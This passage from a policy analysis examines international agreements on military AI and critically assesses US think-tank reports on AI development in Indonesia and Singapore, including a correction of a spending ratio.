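The US State Department announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Hoffman and Kim's brief came out a month later, so it cannot have inspired the Declaration. The Declaration, which is not legally binding, originally contained twelve practices. By October, the State Department had not announced any endorsing states. A version with ten measures followed, and Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the Declaration.

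The ten-measure text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reaches further than the Pentagon directive because its definition of AI includes software that makes recommendations. Much of it resembles the brief. States that endorse it agree to:

- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses;
- train users to resist automation bias;
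- give each system well-defined uses and test it rigorously;
- be able to shut down a system that misbehaves;
- release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

It contains no commitment to restraint in attacking other states' AI, does not require that only people judge an adversary's intent, and does not mention nuclear weapons.

Endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, calling it a step towards centralised global control.

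The summits have continued with less support. About 60 countries endorsed the outcome documents in 2023 and 2024. Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and that neither the United States nor China did. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that governments care less about the risks. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that middle powers use the summits to take over some of the Declaration's practical work, such as helping other militaries learn to use AI safely.

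### Agreements between the United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a notable change for China, which two months earlier had refused to endorse the outcome document of a summit in Seoul, mainly because of the document's language on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

The understanding matches Hoffman and Kim's suggestion to keep AI out of some areas altogether, but it covers only the decision to launch. Both countries remain free to use AI in the warning systems that inform that decision. A president who orders a strike because of a false alarm from an AI system would still be in control in the sense the two leaders meant. The leaders also gave no way to check compliance.

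Its standing in 2026 is unclear. In October 2025, Mexico introduced a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

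On Bessent's account, it would change little about decision support. A human already approves the strikes that Maven helps to plan, so the United States could comply without changing anything. Hoffman and Kim were concerned with what that human knows and how much time they have to question it.

An agreement from September 2026 may be more useful. After a summit in Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the invented case of the false radar signals, the first navy could use a trusted line to ask why its rival had launched fighters, though it might not want to admit what it had done. It is also uncertain whether the AI channel will cover military systems, because the Chinese statement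 gave few details.

### Would the Geneva rules cover decision support?

Most of the safeguards have probably not been adopted. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that defines such weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Decision support falls outside that definition because it leaves the choice to a person.

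The experts could still affect some of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. If the final text included that phrase, a government might argue that an officer who approves targets every few seconds does not have meaningful control, and software that recommends targets could then come under the rules. The rules would not cover a model that estimates whether a fleet is about to attack, because it doesn't apply force.

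The UN General Assembly has been discussing military AI more broadly, which makes it a more likely place for rules on decision support. But the Geneva talks ended without a full mandate to negotiate a treaty. Just Security had predicted in February 2026 that, in that case, supporters of a treaty would turn to the General Assembly, and states would then be unlikely to agree to another formal process there on military AI in general.

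## What did Kim's reports on Indonesia and Singapore advise the United States to do?

Kim's reports on Indonesia and Singapore advised the United States to offer both countries more training and more help with AI rules, but the reports differed on how open it should be about doing this to compete with China. Both reports are mostly about business, education and regulation. Neither country has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, and both want to work with the United States and China without taking sides, so Washington can't count on them as it might count on Japan.

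### Indonesia's promise and its weak points

Indonesia had nearly 200 million internet users when Goode and Kim wrote about it in August 2021. A year earlier, its government had published a national AI strategy, the second in Southeast Asia after Singapore's. A 2018 survey found that 24.6 percent of Indonesian organisations used AI, compared with 17.1 percent in Thailand and 9.9 percent in Singapore. Indonesian researchers published 38,204 AI papers in five years, the most in the region and not far behind South Korea's 51,639.

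Both figures overstate Indonesia's strength in AI. South Korea has about a fifth of Indonesia's population, so it produced far more papers per person. The survey counted organisations that used AI, which is weak evidence of how much they used it. In their later report on Singapore, Goode and colleagues put 2019 investment in AI at $68 per person in Singapore and $0.20 in Indonesia, so it is hard to believe that Indonesia was ahead.

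Goode and Kim were frank about the country's problems. Indonesia has about 6,000 inhabited islands to connect, and it ranked 57th out of 100 countries in an index of internet access. They blamed this partly on the country's reliance on badly run state-owned companies. In 2018 only 9.3 percent of Indonesians over 25 had a bachelor's degree, the lowest share in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and startups were poaching one another's staff. In 2019 Indonesia had the highest rate of malware in the Asia-Pacific region. Goode and Kim warned that attackers could target the data used to train AI systems, a danger that military AI also faces.

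In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goode and Kim suggested that the shortage of skilled people was the most important obstacle. Foreign companies were helping, but on a small scale. Google had given $1 million to young job seekers, about 50 cents for each of the two million Indonesians who enter the workforce every year. They concluded that foreign training would never be enough, and that Indonesia's government and leading technology companies had to teach digital skills on a large scale themselves. This limits what any American programme could achieve.

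### How China and the United States invested

China's government and companies were active in Indonesia. In January 2021, China and Indonesia signed a cybersecurity agreement, the first of its kind between China and another country. A few months earlier, the telecoms company Huawei had agreed to train 100,000 Indonesians in cloud computing, AI and 5G. Chinese investors provided 95 percent of the money invested in Indonesian startups in 2017, and in 2018 the internet company Tencent led a $1.5 billion funding round for Gojek, a ride-hailing and payments company.

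American companies spent heavily too. Google led a $920 million investment in Gojek, and Amazon planned three data centres in West Java costing nearly $3 billion. But the US government left most of the work to them. It ran some exchanges and a military cybersecurity programme, and otherwise dealt with Indonesia on cyber issues mainly through ASEAN. About 15,000 Indonesians were studying in China, compared with 8,000 in the United States.

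Goode and Kim also compared investment in Indonesia's "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion. They left out the earliest funding rounds and undisclosed sums, and had no data for one of the companies. The comparison therefore shows who backed Indonesia's best-known firms but is little evidence about smaller AI companies.

Goode and Kim feared that China would use its stakes in Indonesian companies to steer them towards the Communist Party's goals. Their best example was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which bought an Indonesian news app and filtered out stories critical of the Chinese government. The app had eight million monthly users, so the filtering was serious, but it was only one case. Most investors may have just wanted to make money. They themselves noted that two Chinese investment firms turned to Indonesia after India rejected the firms' proposals.

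### The advice on Indonesia

Goode and Kim wanted the US government to take on some of the work it had left to companies, which can build data centres but can't negotiate how two governments will protect citizens' data. They called for high-level agreements, including a separate partnership on cyberspace that would cover regulation, data privacy and the security of public digital infrastructure.

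On talent, they advised American universities, vocational schools and community colleges to recruit more actively in Indonesia through the State Department's education fairs. They also recommended that Congress fund more research and study exchanges. China offered more free places, but most Indonesian students thought the United States had the best education. Students who went to the United States could also learn American standards for responsible AI. The advice is sensible, but exchanges mostly reach people who are already well educated, and Indonesia's talent shortage starts much earlier in their schooling.

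Goode and Kim's other concern was anti-democratic influence, meaning censorship and surveillance. They urged Indonesia to work with the United States and other democracies to set limits on surveillance before the technology became widespread. Jakarta had already connected more than 5,000 street cameras, and an Indonesian company, Nodeflux, was supplying surveillance technology to the national police. Because some of the demand and supply was Indonesian, keeping Chinese companies out would not have removed the danger, but rules on what the police may do would have helped regardless of who made the cameras.

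### Singapore's strengths and its talent gap

Singapore had money and a capable government, and Goode and colleagues thought the United States could learn from it. In 2019 Singapore introduced a fast track for AI patents, which cut the wait from 2–4 years to less than six months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba got a patent in three months. Singapore ranked 12th in the world for AI patent applications, with 661, and its patents grew by 214 percent between 2017 and 2020. Goode and colleagues thought the fast track was already helping, but it started more than halfway through that period. Faster decisions also make a country more attractive to foreign companies without making its own researchers more inventive. The two companies with the most Singaporean AI patents both belonged to the Chinese ride-hailing group DiDi.

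Singapore also had an ethical framework for companies, the Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019. It asked companies to make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and to decide how closely a person should supervise each system. Goode and colleagues found that it overlapped a great deal with the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, although Singapore's framework did not mention surveillance. The framework was voluntary, and they found no reports on whether companies followed it, so they said only that the two countries agreed "at least on paper".

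Singapore's main weakness was a shortage of talent. Goode and colleagues wrote that it had only 2,800 graduates in information and communications technology in 2020, against an expected demand for 60,000 workers through 2024. That compares one year of graduates with several years of demand. At 2,800 a year, Singapore would produce 14,000 graduates from 2020 to 2024, leaving a shortfall of about 46,000. Retraining reduces the shortfall further. One programme had taught more than 10,000 adults new skills and placed them in technology jobs since 2016, according to MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021), a press release on the website of Singapore's digital ministry. The gap was still large, and the main AI apprenticeship took only 25 to 35 people at a time.

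Goode and colleagues also found "little indication" that Singapore wanted to use AI for military purposes. They relied on published government documents, mainly a national strategy whose first projects covered transport, smart cities, health care, education and public safety. A government would not describe its military plans in a civilian strategy, so the finding is weak evidence about what Singapore's armed forces were doing.

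### Does Singapore spend 18 times as much?

The most striking number in the Singapore report is that the government's spending on AI research was 18 times the American level as a share of GDP. Goode and colleagues added two Singaporean budgets, worth $490.8 million together, and compared them with US federal spending of "a little over $1.5 million". The American figure is a misprint. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, from the US government programme that tracks this spending, gives it as $1.5 billion. With GDP in 2021 of roughly $424 billion for Singapore and $23.3 trillion for the United States, the calculation is:

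Singapore: $490.8 million / $424 billion ≈ 0.116 percent

United States: $1.5 billion / $23.3 trillion ≈ 0.0064 percent

The first is about 18 times the second, so Goode and colleagues must have calculated with the right number and then misprinted it. With $1.5 million, the ratio would have been about 18,000. The Indonesia report has a similar error. It gives the debt of state-owned construction companies as more than $11 trillion, about ten times the size of Indonesia's economy.

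A bigger problem is that the two figures cover different lengths of time. The American figure is the budget request for 2021 alone. The Singaporean figure combines money from two multi-year plans. MDDI listed S$500 million under RIE 2020 and another S$180 million under RIE 2025. Lee (2026), in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, described the first round of funding as more than S$500 million from 2019 to 2023. If Singapore spent the whole $490.8 million over five years, it spent about $98 million a year, and the ratio falls from 18 to 3.6. The ratio is even lower if the spending took longer.

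The American figure also leaves out defence spending. For 2021 the White House listed $459 million for AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $290 million for its Joint AI Center. Adding these lowers the ratio to about 2.4, although Singapore's total may leave out military research too.

Newer budgets give a similar result. Singapore has set aside S$1 billion, or about US$779 million, for public AI research from 2025 to 2030. NITRD recorded a US request of $3.3 billion for 2025 alone. Relative to GDP, Singapore's yearly spending is about two and a half times the American level. Goode and colleagues were right that Singapore makes an unusually large effort for its size, but they overstated it about fivefold.

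### The advice on Singapore

Goode and colleagues advised the United States to work with Singapore on norms for AI, both in international bodies and through ASEAN. The two governments had agreed in 2022 to bring their AI governance frameworks closer together. Standards agreed with Singapore might also spread to its neighbours, since other ASEAN members already followed it on cybersecurity, where it had spent about $22 million on a regional training centre.

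To ease the talent shortage in both countries, the reports proposed exchanges like the $15 million Fulbright programme for science and technology in Indonesia. Singapore already had such agreements with China but apparently none with the United States. The reports noted that American immigration rules would hinder these exchanges.

They also suggested that the two countries share lessons on giving researchers data and computing power. Singapore's AI Makerspace offered companies free datasets and pre-trained models, while the United States was still planning its National AI Research Resource. This was probably the easiest recommendation to carry out, because neither country would have to change its policy towards China.

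Their firmest advice was that the United States should not treat Singapore as an instrument in its competition with China. Singapore had said it did not want this, and Goode and colleagues expected it to resist. It also had a lot to lose, because 34 percent of the 28,838 AI papers published in Singapore between 2010 and 2022 had a co-author in mainland China, while 19 percent had one in the United States. Goode and colleagues also named a Chinese government foundation as the top funder of Singaporean AI research, with 4,396 papers. This is weaker evidence than the co-authorship figures, because they gave the same number for Singapore's own Ministry of Education, and one of the two is probably a copying error.

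The earlier Indonesia report argued differently. It opens with an Indonesian ambassador's statement that "We do not wish to choose between China and the United States", but much of its case for American help is that China will otherwise shape Indonesia's AI. Goode and Kim hoped that help with education would assure Indonesia that the United States had motives besides countering China, though an Indonesian official who read the report might have doubted this.

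There was some reason to treat the countries differently. Singapore had its own AI rules and the staff to develop them, while Indonesia had few, so a foreign power could influence it more easily. The practical advice was also much the same for both. But the warning about Singapore applies just as well to Indonesia, which is at least as attached to its independence. Goode and colleagues did not fully follow that warning, as they called talent exchanges "especially important" because China already had them.

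### Indonesia since 2021

Goode and Kim's doubts about Indonesia have proved more accurate than their hopes. In June 2026, Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) described the country's progress as slow compared with Singapore and Malaysia, which had attracted billions of dollars from global technology companies. President Prabowo Subianto had not yet signed a draft regulation telling ministries how to adopt AI from 2026 to 2029. An earlier version of the plan, listed in OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), was supposed to start in 2025. Its priorities include governance, talent and infrastructure, where Goode and Kim had found the main gaps.

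They had also warned that regulation was not keeping pace with the technology. Noer and Putra's *Consolidation Without Completion* (2026) reported that in mid-2026 Indonesia still had no binding general framework for AI, because ministries could not agree on two draft regulations. In September a deputy minister said the government was still preparing its rules on AI ethics, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that month that presidential orders would not be enough anyway for such an important technology. However, the data protection bill that was stuck in 2021 has become law.

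Infrastructure is growing quickly, and the government wanted to raise data centre capacity from 600 to 1,650 megawatts by the end of 2026. But Noer and Putra found that digital infrastructure was still concentrated in the cities, that training for civil servants was uneven, and that the country relied heavily on foreign AI tools and cloud services.

Indonesia has not chosen between American and Chinese rules, a choice Goode and Kim feared it might have to make. Its draft ethics regulation borrows risk categories from the European Union and principles from ASEAN, and largely leaves companies to assess themselves. Its dealings with the United States still seem to run mostly through business. *President Prabowo Highlights Indonesia's Transformation Agenda in Washington, D.C* (2026), from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, describes the president presenting his plans for digital classrooms at the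 US Chamber of Commerce in February. One visit is weak evidence, but it looks more like the company-led relationship Goode and Kim criticised than the government partnership they wanted.

### Singapore since 2023

Singapore has kept investing but is still short of experts. The research plan announced in MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) makes talent one of three priorities and aims to support people from before university through to professorships. Singapore has also run into limits on data centre growth, which Goode and colleagues did not discuss. Lee reported a minister's warning that the country already has one of the region's densest concentrations of data centres and must manage any expansion carefully. Some of the demand is going to the Indonesian island of Batam, a 40-minute ferry ride away.

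The judgement that Singapore would stay neutral looks right. Its national AI programme developed Sea-Lion, a language model for Southeast Asian languages, with S$70 million in funding. According to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*, the version released in October 2025 builds on Alibaba's model Qwen. Companies that have adopted Sea-Lion include GoTo, the Indonesian group that Gojek formed with the online marketplace Tokopedia. An Indonesian company can therefore end up using Chinese technology through a Singaporean government product, which would be hard to prevent with an agreement between Washington and Jakarta alone.

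The advice on norms has held up less well, mainly because US policy has changed. Goode and colleagues assumed that the United States would keep promoting shared rules for AI, but since 2025 it has withdrawn from much of the international work on military AI. The United States and Singapore could still cooperate on civilian standards, but Singapore now has less reason to expect American support to last.
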